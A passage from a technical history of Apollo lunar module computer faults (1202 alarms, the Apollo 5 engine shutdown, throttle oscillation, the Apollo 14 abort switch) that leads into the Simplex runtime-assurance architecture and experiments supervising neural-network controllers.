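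Hamilton's letter fits the braking phase better than the approach phase, because the restart removed optional work during braking, but there was no optional display left to remove during the approach. She also wrote that she doubted the landing would have succeeded if the computer had not detected the overload and recovered from it. Her colleagues broadly agreed. Cherry believed the restarts had kept the program from becoming "hopelessly snarled up", and Eyles argued that an executive with fixed time slots would have failed.

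### Unfinished jobs that could resume

Clearing the old copies of SERVICER also removed a danger that the programmers did not fully understand until after the flight. Klumpp studied what would happen if the loss of computer time was intermittent. One copy of SERVICER could stop while sending attitude commands, and newer copies could then run. If the computer later had time to spare before a restart cleared the queue, the old copy could resume where it had stopped and send commands to the autopilot based on measurements several seconds out of date.

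Separate storage for each job did not prevent this, because a core set or VAC area protected only a job's temporary results. SERVICER kept other values in memory locations that all its copies shared. *LUMINARY memo 138*, written in 1970, warned that a stack of SERVICER jobs could produce "completely wrong throttle and attitude commands". In one special case, the program could jump to an arbitrary place in the code. According to the memo, Apollo 11 avoided these effects by luck.

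The executive's alarm could not reliably warn of this danger, because it went off only when storage ran out. A brief overload might leave one or two unfinished copies, which could resume and send bad commands while plenty of storage remained. A heavier overload would fill the storage sooner and trigger a restart that removed the old copies, so a brief overload could be harder to detect and, in this respect, more dangerous.

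After Apollo 11, Eyles added a warning to *LGC-Astronaut Interfaces During Landing*, the crew's guide to the landing program. He told astronauts that frequent 1201 and 1202 alarms meant a serious overload, and that they should be ready for further trouble, such as swings in the craft's attitude, that might make it impossible to continue the landing.

Klumpp devised a correction in time for Apollo 13 that had the computer occasionally drop a whole SERVICER job to catch up. It applied only to the automatic form of P66, the mode that needed the most computer time. In *What To Do About TLOSS For Apollo 14*, Eyles (1970) considered extending it to every program that ran while the engine was firing.

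A more thorough solution was to start each guidance cycle only when the previous one had finished, which Norton (1970) called an "adaptive" guidance cycle. Under a heavy load the cycle would take longer than two seconds, but unfinished copies could never accumulate. The laboratory had proposed a variable guidance period for the Apollo 11 program in November 1968, but the proposal was turned down on 21 January 1969, six months before the landing. Eyles and his colleagues later got a version working that withstood very large losses of time. It never flew, because NASA did not want major changes to the landing software with so few missions left.

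### What the crew saw

A light marked PROG came on with the first alarm, and the restart blanked the computer's display for about eight seconds. At a debriefing in Houston on 4 August, Armstrong said that this had seemed like a long time and that he had never expected the display to light up again, according to Eyles's notes (1969). He "just kept flying". Below 10,000 feet he could still check altitude and speed on separate cockpit instruments. Their readings looked reasonable, so he could tell that the guidance system was still working while its main display was dark.

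Aldrin had to request the alarm code, 1202, and did not know what it meant. The crew carried a card listing alarm codes, but it did not include the two that occurred.

Hamilton remembers the alarms as an example of her priority displays, which interrupted the normal display and offered the astronauts a choice of responses. Eyles's guide describes an alarm that worked this way in a later version of the program. If the landing radar's antenna did not move when commanded, code 523 appeared on the display. The astronaut could then stop using the radar for good, check the antenna again, or continue with the data.

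The 1201 and 1202 alarms were much less helpful. By Cherry's account, the executive turned on the light, stored the code and started the restart. The standard landing display returned because the restart had removed the display that Aldrin had requested. Hamilton also wrote that the alarm displays reminded the astronauts to return the radar switch to its correct position. That is hard to reconcile with the flight, because the code indicated only that the computer had run out of storage, not why, and the switch stayed in the troublesome position until after the landing.

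### The decision to continue

The alarm was useful because a few people in Houston had recently studied what it meant. Shortly before the mission, Mission Control had aborted a simulated landing because of a 1201 alarm when it could safely have continued. Jack Garman, a 24-year-old NASA software engineer, had helped the trainers devise the fault, according to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms*. The mistake frightened everyone, and flight director Gene Kranz ordered a review of every alarm in the program.

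Garman did much of the work. In a 2001 interview quoted by Texas Standard's *‘The Eagle Has Landed’*, he recalled that the review covered even alarms that "could not possibly happen" and existed only for testing. The reviewers had to work out what effects each alarm would have and whether the mission could go on, but they did not need to find its cause. In a passage from the interview published by collectSPACE (2016), Garman recalled writing the results by hand and putting the list under the glass on his console.

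The response to the 1202 alarm was to continue the landing unless the alarm came too often or the craft strayed from its planned path. Nobody knew during the landing why the computer was overloaded, but controllers could observe both conditions from Earth and did not need to know the cause.

Armstrong reported the alarm and soon asked Houston for "a reading on the 1202 program alarm". Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, had to decide whether to continue the landing. Garman, supporting him from a back room, said "go". Russ Larson of MIT gave a thumbs-up, and later admitted that he had been too scared to speak. Bales reported his decision to Kranz, and Charlie Duke radioed it to the crew. In Jones's transcript, Duke's answer comes 27 seconds after Armstrong's first report. When the 1201 alarm appeared in the approach phase, Duke took about six seconds to tell the crew that it was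 the "same type" and that they could continue.

Martin remembers Garman's reasoning differently. In his version, Garman was convinced that any calculations the computer failed to complete could not be essential. That would have been a poor reason, since the calculation at risk was the landing guidance. The rule from the review was sounder because it depended on the craft's actual path. About 70 seconds after the first alarm, the engine throttled down exactly when the controllers and crew expected, which further reassured them.

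Aldrin said years later that he had known nothing about the review and was "very much in the dark" when the alarm came, which he considered a failure of communication. The astronauts still wanted to land. Armstrong explained after the flight that simulations had made them quick to abort, but that on the real flight "we are spring-loaded to the land position".

The alarms still distracted the crew. Armstrong had planned to study the landing site from the start of the approach phase. The computer displayed an angle that showed him where to look through the markings on his window to see the spot it was steering toward. But he was concerned with clearing the alarms and making sure he could control the craft. He told the debriefers, "Most of the attention was directed inside the cockpit", and he did not look properly at the landing area until he was below 2,000 feet.

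By then he had less time to choose a site. He thought he could have started using the window markings somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 feet if the alarms had not distracted him. He flew past the boulders and landed with about 45 seconds of usable fuel left. The engine ran 36 seconds longer than planned, almost entirely because of that detour. Looking earlier might have shortened the detour, but the craft was already heading several miles beyond its target for reasons unrelated to the alarms.

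### Finding the cause

The astronauts were due to leave the Moon the next day, and NASA did not want them to launch with an unexplained fault. Martin and his colleagues at MIT worked through the night. They knew the computer had been running slowly, and they tried every abnormal condition they could think of in their simulators, without success.

George Silver, an MIT engineer who usually worked at the launch site, identified the cause. He had seen the rendezvous radar interface flood the computer with pulses during the LM-1 tests. Martin recalls meeting him by chance and asking whether he had ever known the computer to run slowly. In Eyles's account, Silver heard the alarms while watching the landing at home and made the connection himself. The engineers then found the switch position in the data radioed from the spacecraft, and after that the instruction in the crew's procedures. Silver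 reached the MIT representatives in Houston less than an hour before liftoff. The crew moved the switch, and the ascent went ahead without alarms.

Training had not exposed the problem because, as Martin later learned, the switch in the trainer was not connected to a real computer. The laboratory's digital simulator did not include the radar pulses, and Cherry told NASA that the simulator would have revealed the overload if it had.

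On 23 July, three days after the landing, Eyles requested a change to the software. The next version of the landing program checked whether the radar switch was in the LGC position and, if it was not, sent a signal that stopped the coupling units from counting. The check was simple to add once the programmers knew about the fault.

Cherry was more worried about similar faults that nobody at the laboratory had recognised yet. Some people had known how the radar interface behaved, and many others had known what a 15 per cent loss of computer time would do to the landing program. "These folks never got together on the subject", he wrote. He proposed "what if" sessions between hardware and software engineers, lectures by the hardware staff, and a review of how accurately the simulators represented the spacecraft. He also wanted hardware engineers to read the crew's checklist, and noted that this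 alone could have prevented the alarms.

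## Apollo's engine monitor, abort switch and backup computer

The faults that worried Cherry would have set off the executive's alarms only if they disturbed the computer. The lunar module's software also contained a few checks on the flight itself, including one that the engine was producing thrust and another for whether the crew had pressed the abort button. Both worked as intended, but they caused trouble because their programmers had relied on assumptions that turned out to be false.

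### The engine shutdown on Apollo 5

Apollo 5 took LM-1, the first lunar module to fly, into Earth orbit without a crew on 22 January 1968. The descent engine was supposed to fire for 38 seconds, but the computer turned it off after about four. The command came from the delta-V monitor, a small piece of code in SERVICER. (Delta-V means a change in velocity.)

*LM-1 Trip Report at MSC* (Sampson, 1968) gives the reasons for such a monitor. Sampson was in Houston with the MIT team during the flight and wrote the memo three days later. The guidance equations divided by the measured change in velocity, so the computer could not start steering until the engine was pushing. The programmers had also been led to believe that an engine that was slow to light might explode.

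According to NASA's *Apollo 5 Mission Report* (1968), the computer turned the engine off if three accelerometer readings in a row, two seconds apart, each showed a velocity gain of less than 45 centimetres per second, or an average acceleration of less than about 0.23 metres per second squared. The first reading came almost at the moment of the start command, so the computer could turn the engine off about four seconds after that command.

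| Time after the start command | What the reading measured |
|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | Small steering jets only |
| 2 seconds | Steering jets for the first half second, and the start of the engine firing |
| 4 seconds | The descent engine alone |

All three readings were too low, and the shutdown command followed at 4.17 seconds. The engine was healthy, and ground controllers later fired it twice more.

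The rule would have worked if the engine had built up thrust within four seconds, but on this flight it started more slowly. NASA attributed this to low pressure in the propellant tanks, because the valves that let in helium to pressurise them opened more than a second after the start command. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, says the engine would have needed six seconds to reach the required speed. Eyles disagrees about the cause. Citing a private communication from George Silver in 2004, he writes that engineers suspected a leaking valve and decided shortly before the flight not to arm the engine until ignition, so the propellant had further to travel. The evidence for low pressure is stronger because Sampson's memo also reports it from the flight data, although both delays may have contributed.

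Eyles says the programmers could easily have made the monitor wait longer, "but nobody told us". Sampson's memo suggests the failure was more widely shared. The programmers had once assumed that the engine would reach its starting thrust in 50 milliseconds. Just before they released the program, Grumman told them it would take about two seconds. They moved their four-second limit into erasable memory so that it could be changed, and asked NASA to approve the limit. NASA's software branch looked up the specification, which gave 2.7 seconds for a normal engine, and approved the limit without asking the propulsion branch about the slowest possible start.

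Grumman also simulated the start at normal tank pressure less than a month before the flight, and the thrust only just met the monitor's limit. A programmer who worked on the simulations recalls in *Apollo Guidance Computer Activities* that he did not know the tanks would be pressurised after the start command. Sampson doubted the limit would have been changed even if more people had known about it.

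The MIT team in Houston quickly saw what had happened and told the guidance officers that they could lengthen the limit by radio. The flight director chose an alternative plan that did not use the computer's guidance. For crewed flights, Sampson reported, the monitor would only display an alarm during the critical firings close to the Moon. Shutting down the engine then could be fatal. The monitor would still shut it down during most manoeuvres in orbit, where a crew would have time to investigate.

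### The throttle on Apollo 11 and Apollo 12

The thrust swings in the first two landings also came from a wrong figure for the engine, but this time no monitor responded. Eyles's throttle routine calculated the engine's thrust from the change in velocity over the previous guidance cycle. The last throttle change had taken effect partway through that cycle, so the measurement missed part of its effect, and the routine added an estimate of the missing part.

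That estimate depended on the engine's lag, which the interface document gave as 0.3 seconds. In a simulation, Eyles tried correcting for 0.1 seconds and then for 0.2. The oscillation seemed to vanish at 0.2, so he kept that value. He admits he disliked how the correction cluttered his code. Klumpp knew that 0.2 was wrong for a lag of 0.3, but he did not insist on changing it because he wanted his colleagues to rely on their own judgement.

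The true lag was about 0.075 seconds. The engine had been improved, but nobody had updated the document. The routine was adding back thrust that the accelerometers had already measured. It overestimated the engine's thrust after an increase and cut back too far, and it made the opposite mistake after a decrease.

The throttle was still barely stable, and small disturbances could make it swing. One disturbance arose because the accelerometers were about four feet in front of the craft's centre of mass. When the craft pitched quickly, they moved up or down with its front, and the computer treated this as a change in the whole craft's vertical speed. Armstrong and the Apollo 12 commander pitched the craft this way many times as they steered towards a landing place.

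The delta-V monitor checked only for too little thrust, while the executive and the six hardware detectors checked the computer. None of them compared the pattern of thrust with what a steady descent required. Nobody recognised the problem until after Apollo 12, when Tillman saw throttle oscillations of about 5 per cent in a simulation at Grumman. He then found the much larger swings in the data from the two landings. Klumpp traced them to the accelerometers' position and the program's outdated value for the engine's lag. J. A. Sorensen of Bellcomm, a company that did engineering analysis for NASA, independently concluded that the engine was faster than the program assumed.

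Klumpp also calculated that if Eyles had corrected for the full 0.3 seconds, the throttle would have been unstable and the engine would have swung rapidly between minimum and maximum thrust. Eyles believes that Mission Control would have blamed the 1202 alarms and that an abort would have been inevitable. If Klumpp's analysis is right, Apollo 11 landed partly because the program did not follow its specification. Eyles has invited someone with no personal stake to check the analysis.

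### The abort switch on Apollo 14

Many of the computer's inputs were discretes, two-valued signals that indicated states such as the position of a switch. The programmers had learned to distrust these signals. Shortly before the Apollo 11 descent, the computer reported that the landing radar antenna was in the wrong position. The crew found the switches set correctly but moved them anyway, and the warning cleared.

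In February 1971, about three hours before Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were due to begin the Apollo 14 descent, ground controllers noticed a false signal that the abort button had been pressed. Eyles, in *In Their Own Words*, says that tapping the panel cleared the signal for a while, which suggested that a loose piece of metal was floating inside the switch. The signal had no effect in orbit, but during the descent it would have sent the craft back up before anyone could intervene.

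*Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009) describes the code responsible, which Eyles had written. Every quarter of a second, it checked a flag named LETABORT, which showed whether aborts were allowed. If they were, and either abort button appeared to be pressed, the computer started an abort program. The code could not distinguish a pressed button from a short circuit.

Clearing LETABORT before the descent would not have been enough, because the ignition routine set it again 0.2 seconds after the engine started. Eyles consulted a printed listing of the program and found another way to block the abort. The monitor also checked MODEREG, the memory location that held the number of the current program, and did not start an abort program if that number was already an abort program's. The crew could therefore block the abort by storing an abort program's number there without running that program.

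This had side effects, because other routines also used MODEREG. With the wrong number in it, the ignition routine would not raise the engine to full thrust or allow the guidance to begin steering. The complete procedure was:

1. Before ignition, Mitchell stored 71, the number of an abort program, in MODEREG.
2. The engine started at low thrust as usual. After 26 seconds, Shepard was to push the throttle to full by hand, and he did so about two seconds late.
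3. Mitchell set the flag that let the guidance begin steering.
4. He cleared LETABORT, which disabled the abort monitor.
5. He put 63, the number of the braking program, back in MODEREG.
6. Shepard returned his throttle control to minimum, which gave the computer control of the engine.

Step 5 mattered because the navigation software used MODEREG to set how much weight to give the landing radar. At 50,000 feet, it should have ignored the difference between the radar's altitude and its own estimate. With the wrong number in MODEREG, it would have corrected for 35 per cent of the difference, making the descent rough.

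Eyles and his colleagues tested the procedure in simulated landings before Houston read it to the crew. The procedure took 61 keystrokes, and Apollo 14 landed safely. But it removed some of the protection the monitor was meant to provide, because if the crew had needed the main computer to abort, Mitchell would first have had to key in another sequence to set LETABORT again.

### Whether these were software errors

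Hamilton stated that no software errors were known to have occurred in flight. Whether these events contradict her depends on what counts as a software error. If a software error is a departure from the program's specification, Apollo 5 and Apollo 14 support her statement, because the delta-V monitor applied its rule correctly and the abort monitor responded correctly to a faulty switch.

The throttle routine is harder to excuse under this definition because it corrected for 0.2 seconds when the document gave 0.3, although the departure probably helped. The word "known" also matters, because the oscillations were in the data from Apollo 11 but nobody noticed them until after the next landing.

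Eyles mostly blames data and documents. He attributes the Apollo 5 shutdown to faulty documentation and complains that the public did not distinguish between a "computer error" and a mistake in the data. The distinction helps show who made a mistake, but it is less useful for judging whether a system is safe. The four-second limit and the 0.2-second correction were part of the software that flew, and changing either number would have changed what the engine did. The Apollo 5 and throttle problems arose where the software met the engine, so they resembled the interface errors that made up most of what Hamilton's group had found before flight.

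A supervisor for a learned controller would contain similar numbers, such as how quickly an aircraft can pull up. Checking the supervisor's code would not reveal that one of them was out of date.

### The abort guidance system

The lunar module had a backup computer that could take over if the main guidance system failed. It was part of the abort guidance system, whose history Kurten (1975) wrote for NASA in *Apollo Experience Report*. The system had to be simple and to operate independently during critical phases. It had to be able to abort at any moment of the powered descent or ascent and to launch from the surface at any time, but it did not have to be able to land.

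The first design for the backup system was little more than a timer that would tilt the craft according to a stored schedule. In 1964, NASA and its contractors required the system to bring the crew back to the command module without outside information and to help the astronauts check the main system. Its first engine firing also had to put the craft in an orbit that stayed at least 30,000 feet above the Moon, because some lunar mountains were 29,000 feet high. A timer could not meet these requirements, so a general-purpose computer replaced it.

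TRW, an aerospace company, built the system as a subcontractor to Grumman and wrote its software under a separate contract with NASA. A TRW requirements document held by ibiblio confirms the software contract. The two computers differed in almost every important respect:

| | Main computer | Abort computer |
|---|---|---|
| Software | MIT | TRW |
| Fixed memory | 36,864 words | 2,048 words |
| Erasable memory | About 2,000 words | 2,048 words |
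| Time to add two numbers | About 23 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| Organisation of work | Jobs with priorities, and timed tasks | Repeating cycles of 20 milliseconds, 40 milliseconds and 2 seconds |
| Motion sensors | On a platform that kept a steady orientation | Fixed to the craft |
| Landing | Yes | No |

Eyles gives the abort computer 6,144 words of memory, but Kurten and Grumman's *Apollo News Reference* both give 4,096. Bill Tindall, who coordinated the planning of Apollo's flight techniques at NASA, wrote in a memo that TRW had fitted a new radar navigation routine into "that dinky computer" and expected to have about 80 words left. The memo is reproduced in Centauri Dreams' *Lunar Landing Backup* (2019).

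During a landing, the abort computer kept its own estimate of the craft's position and continually calculated how to return to orbit. The crew compared the abort computer's figures for altitude, rate of descent and orientation with those of the main system. To use the abort computer, they would set the guidance switch to the abort system and press the abort button. In a simulated abort close to the surface on Virtual AGC, the upper half of the craft separates from the lower half and climbs into an orbit where the command module can reach it.

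### How close it came to a modern backup controller

The abort guidance system is a better precedent for a backup controller than the executive. The executive could restart the landing program, but the restarted program used the same equations and engine data. The abort system could take over with a different program on a different computer, and its job was easier. It needed data on how the craft moved and where the command module was, but not on why the main computer had failed. Engineers could put a similar backup beside a neural network without being able to explain the network's commands.

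People, however, decided whether to switch. The abort system supplied a second set of readings, but no monitor compared them with the first and changed controllers automatically. Comparing the readings could also be misleading. On Apollo 10, which flew close to the Moon without landing, the crew saw the two systems' readings of the craft's angle to the horizontal differ by 20 degrees. Neither system was faulty, because one gave the actual angle and the other gave the angle projected onto the plane of the orbit.

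The abort computer was not fully independent of the main computer. It copied its position and velocity from the main computer ten minutes before the descent, and its orientation five minutes before. This reduced the errors that had built up in its own sensors, but also brought in any error from the main computer. On Apollo 11, the main computer did not detect that the craft was heading beyond its target. If the underlying error was already present when the abort computer copied the data, both computers would have had the same wrong position, a common-cause failure that comparing them would not have exposed.

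The comparison also would not have been a good way to find the throttle problem, because the craft's altitude and rate of descent stayed close to what the crew expected. If the engine had become violently unstable, the crew could have escaped by switching to the abort system, but they would have had to give up the landing.

Switching controllers also carried risks. On Apollo 10, the abort system was in control when the two halves of the craft separated. The system was working, but someone had earlier selected the wrong mode, one that pointed the craft at the command module. When the system went into automatic control, it swung the craft rapidly towards the command module because that mode had no limit on rotation speed.

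Apollo 5 had shown that returning control to the main computer could also go wrong. The flight did not carry the abort guidance system, so after the engine shutdown, ground controllers used a simpler backup that ran a stored sequence of commands. During that sequence the craft dropped its lower half. When the controllers returned control to the main computer, its autopilot was still using the mass of the whole craft. It fired the steering jets for too long, overshot, and fired them again in the other direction. According to NASA, one of the two propellant supplies for the jets ran out within five minutes.

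Sampson and a colleague from MIT pleaded with the controllers to correct the mass, saying any rough guess would be better than the number in the computer. The controllers were still trying to work out a proper value when they began to lose radio contact. They had used some of their time to change the delta-V monitor's limit from 4 seconds to 60.

A modern system that switches between controllers has to pass on such information every time. The Apollo record offers only limited evidence of how well the abort system would have done so in an emergency. The abort system controlled a descent engine firing on Apollo 9 and a long ascent engine firing on Apollo 10, where its measurement of the remaining velocity differed from the main system's by only 1 metre per second in about 230. It controlled no engine firings on Apollo 11. The main guidance system never failed during a landing, so no crew had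 to rely on the backup to get away from the Moon.

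## The Simplex architecture and its guarantee

On the lunar module, the crew compared the two guidance systems and decided whether to switch. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed Simplex, in which software makes this decision many times a second. A monitor checks whether a trusted backup controller could still recover the system if the main controller kept control for one more cycle. If not, the backup takes over at once.

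### A controller nobody has to trust

Simplex began as a way to upgrade software in factories and military systems without shutting them down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department whose improvement to a manufacturing process never reached the plant. The last change to the plant's control code had stopped production, and the line manager did not want another. The usual protection was to run the software on several computers and use the output of the majority, but this did not help with upgrades. If a minority of the computers ran the new software, the others would outvote it whenever its output differed, and if a majority ran it, the system would follow its output even when a bug made that output wrong.

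Sha and colleagues instead kept a trusted controller running beside the new one. The two could issue different commands as long as both met the same safety requirements. Oxygen masks back up an airliner's pressurised cabin in a similar way, since they are a poor substitute but keep the passengers alive. To demonstrate the idea, the team used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran. The bugs could not make the control worse than the trusted controller's.

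*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) presented the design as a general principle. Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's doctoral students, summarises it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small, verified routine stops it from adding, deleting or altering items and then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one does the sorting.

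Control is harder than sorting because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's monitor instead checks what the command would lead to. It rejects a command that might make the system unstable and accepts any other without establishing that it is right. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler second one based on the Boeing 747's control rules, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the second one can handle.

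### Recoverable states

A monitor that checked only whether the system had already become unsafe would act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller could stop it in time.

Simplex therefore uses a stricter test. The state of a system is the set of quantities needed to predict its motion, such as position and speed. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, taking over from there, would keep the system safe from then on. The set of recoverable states, *R*, has two properties:

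1. No state in *R* is unsafe.
2. If the system is in *R* and the backup controls it for one cycle, it will still be in *R*.

The switching rule follows from these properties. Before each cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the main controller's command would produce. If that state is in *R*, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise it uses the backup's command.

Suppose the system starts in *R*. In any cycle that begins in *R*, either the monitor allows a command that leads to another state in *R*, or the backup takes over and keeps the system in *R* by the second property. The system therefore never leaves *R*, and by the first property it is never unsafe.

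The proof does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, so the controller could be a neural network, a buggy program or a person. In one of Sha's examples, a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it. But engineers need an accurate model of the system they are controlling and a backup whose behaviour they can predict.

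Finding *R* can be difficult. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard method for systems with linear equations of motion. An optimisation program produces both a backup controller and an ellipsoid of states from which that controller can recover. Engineers have used the method for designs as complicated as an automatic landing system for the F-16 fighter. There is no equally direct method for nonlinear systems.

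### A car approaching an obstacle

For a car that only has to stop before a fixed obstacle, *R* is easy to find. If the backup brakes at a constant rate *b*, a car travelling at speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). A state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At worst, the learned controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² for the whole of the next cycle:

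- Distance covered in that cycle: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
- Speed at the end of it: 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
- Distance needed to stop from that speed: 20.2² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40.80 m
- Total: 42.81 m

If the obstacle is closer than about 42.8 metres, the backup must brake now. If the monitor waits another cycle, the car may no longer be able to stop. The calculation relies on several assumptions:

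- The obstacle does not move, and the car heads straight for it.
- The car's sensors can detect the obstacle from more than 42.8 metres away.
- The measurements of distance and speed are exact and up to date. (The Cruise robotaxi collision of 2023 involved errors in what a car perceived.)
- The learned controller cannot accelerate the car at more than 2 m/s², even downhill.
- The brakes reach 5 m/s² immediately and keep it up until the car stops.
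- The monitor and the backup run on time in every cycle, and the switch between controllers works.
- Stopping just short of the obstacle is safe, and so is braking hard in front of the traffic behind.

Small errors in these assumptions can cause a collision. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 42.8 metres will hit the obstacle at about 7.6 m/s, or 27 kilometres per hour. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car needs about 4 metres more to stop. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a car with better brakes. The delta-V monitor on Apollo 5 had the same weakness, because its rule suited an engine that started faster.

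### False alarms and switching back

The designer could plan for the wet road by assuming the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s². The car would then have to switch at about 53 metres. But on a dry road, any switch between 53 and 42.8 metres would be a false alarm, because the car could still have stopped. Even at 42.8 metres, the learned controller might have been about to brake by itself.

The monitor can reduce false alarms by checking the command the learned controller has given, instead of assuming the worst possible command. If the command is to hold a steady speed, the car can continue until it is 42 metres away. This requires the monitor to see each command before the car carries it out.

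The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive an unnecessary intervention is and how much harm a missed one could do. Hobbs and colleagues compare aircraft with lifts. An unnecessary manoeuvre in a fighter interrupts its mission, and pilots who lose confidence in the system may turn it off. Lift doors that reopen when nobody is in the way delay passengers by a few seconds, but doors that fail to detect a person could injure them. A lift designer should therefore accept more false alarms than an aircraft designer.

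The system also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller after an intervention. In the original Simplex design, the main controller stayed disabled until a person turned it back on. That is reasonable for a faulty software upgrade, but impractical for a car that has to continue its journey after braking to avoid a parked van.

Returning control to the learned controller as soon as the danger has passed can cause rapid switching, or "chatter", which wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. Suppose the backup takes over at 42.80 metres in the example above. After one cycle of braking, the car is 40.83 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 19.5 m/s. At that speed the rule requires only 40.77 metres, so the learned controller gets control back. If it accelerates, the backup has to brake again a tenth of a second later.

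Designers can prevent this with a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. Some systems continue the backup's manoeuvre until the vehicle is clearly out of danger, as the F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system does. Others simulate the next few cycles and return control only if the main controller would not trigger another switch.

The main controller also needs up-to-date information before it takes over again. When Sha and colleagues replaced one program with another, they first ran the new program on live data without using its output, and switched only once that output had settled. The Apollo 5 autopilot wasted propellant because it regained control with an outdated value for the vehicle's mass.

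### Filters that alter a command

A supervisor can change the main controller's commands just enough to keep them safe, instead of replacing the controller. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. In each cycle, the filter works out which commands are safe and chooses the one closest to the main controller's command, so a command that is already safe passes through unchanged.

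A filter has to intervene before the last possible moment to act smoothly. The car's stopping margin is its distance from the obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop. At 20 m/s and 50 metres away, the margin is 10 metres. Suppose the filter lets the car lose at most a tenth of its margin per cycle, which is 1 metre here. Holding a steady speed would use up 2 metres of margin, so the filter makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s². Under the switching rule, the car would have continued freely until it was about 42 metres from the obstacle and then braked at 5 m/s².

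To brake more gently, the filter has to intervene earlier. With this rule, it starts to slow a car travelling steadily at 20 m/s when the car is 60 metres from the obstacle. A filter also needs more computing power than a switch, and in a complicated system it may fail to find a safe command in time, so it still needs a fallback.

### Experiments with neural networks

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses Simplex to supervise and improve neural networks. While the backup is in control, the system continues to compute the network's commands without executing them. It simulates each command for one step, scores the result and retrains the network, with a large penalty for any command that would have led outside *R*.

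In one simulation, a network drove a small rover to a target through a field of 12 round obstacles. The rover had 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The backup controller braked to a stop, turned to a safe heading and moved off again. At top speed, the backup took over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and the network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

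The rover made 10,000 trips from random starting points, and the backup had to take over in 456 of them. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone, before and after the retraining that took place during those trips:

| Result in 1,000 test trips | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Gave a command that led outside *R* | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

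The retraining used about 71,000 updates and helped more than 3 million further steps of ordinary training did. But even in the obstacle field where it had trained, the network still made a dangerous choice in 8 of 1,000 trips, so it still needed the supervisor.

In the other main experiment, a network controlled the insulin dose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The backup could only turn the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already received. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. However, the supervisor predicted the patient's blood sugar with the same equations as the simulation, so the experiment does not show how well the supervisor would protect a patient whose body responded differently.

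Phan and colleagues also found that a supervisor can spoil a network's training. They trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum while a supervisor replaced every dangerous command with a safe one. Networks that learned from the replacement commands still gave a dangerous command in all 1,000 tests without the supervisor. Networks that were instead penalized for their own dangerous commands gave none. In the first method, training never included the consequences of the networks' mistakes.

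Both systems needed a backup that engineers could prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by having the monitor check the backup's plans as well. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup adds a series of further commands that should bring the system to lasting safety, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping.
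3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the plan in storage.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan, which the monitor has already approved. Neither controller has to be correct, but the system must start with a safe plan, and the monitor and its model of the system must be correct.

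Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected the new plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a permitted minimum of 1.7.

They then simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks that imitated a collision-avoidance system for drones, most of whose testing had involved only two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues compared those networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart:

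| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With fifteen aircraft under Black-Box Simplex, the flight paths formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

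The checks may not be fast enough in flight. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. One processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, while the aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. Without faster or parallel computation, a real system would often have to use its stored plan.

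More recent work covers much larger networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that process language and images. The agenda uses Simplex as the last layer of protection. It also proposes that the networks convert camera images into an explicit description of objects, positions and relationships that conventional software can check, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

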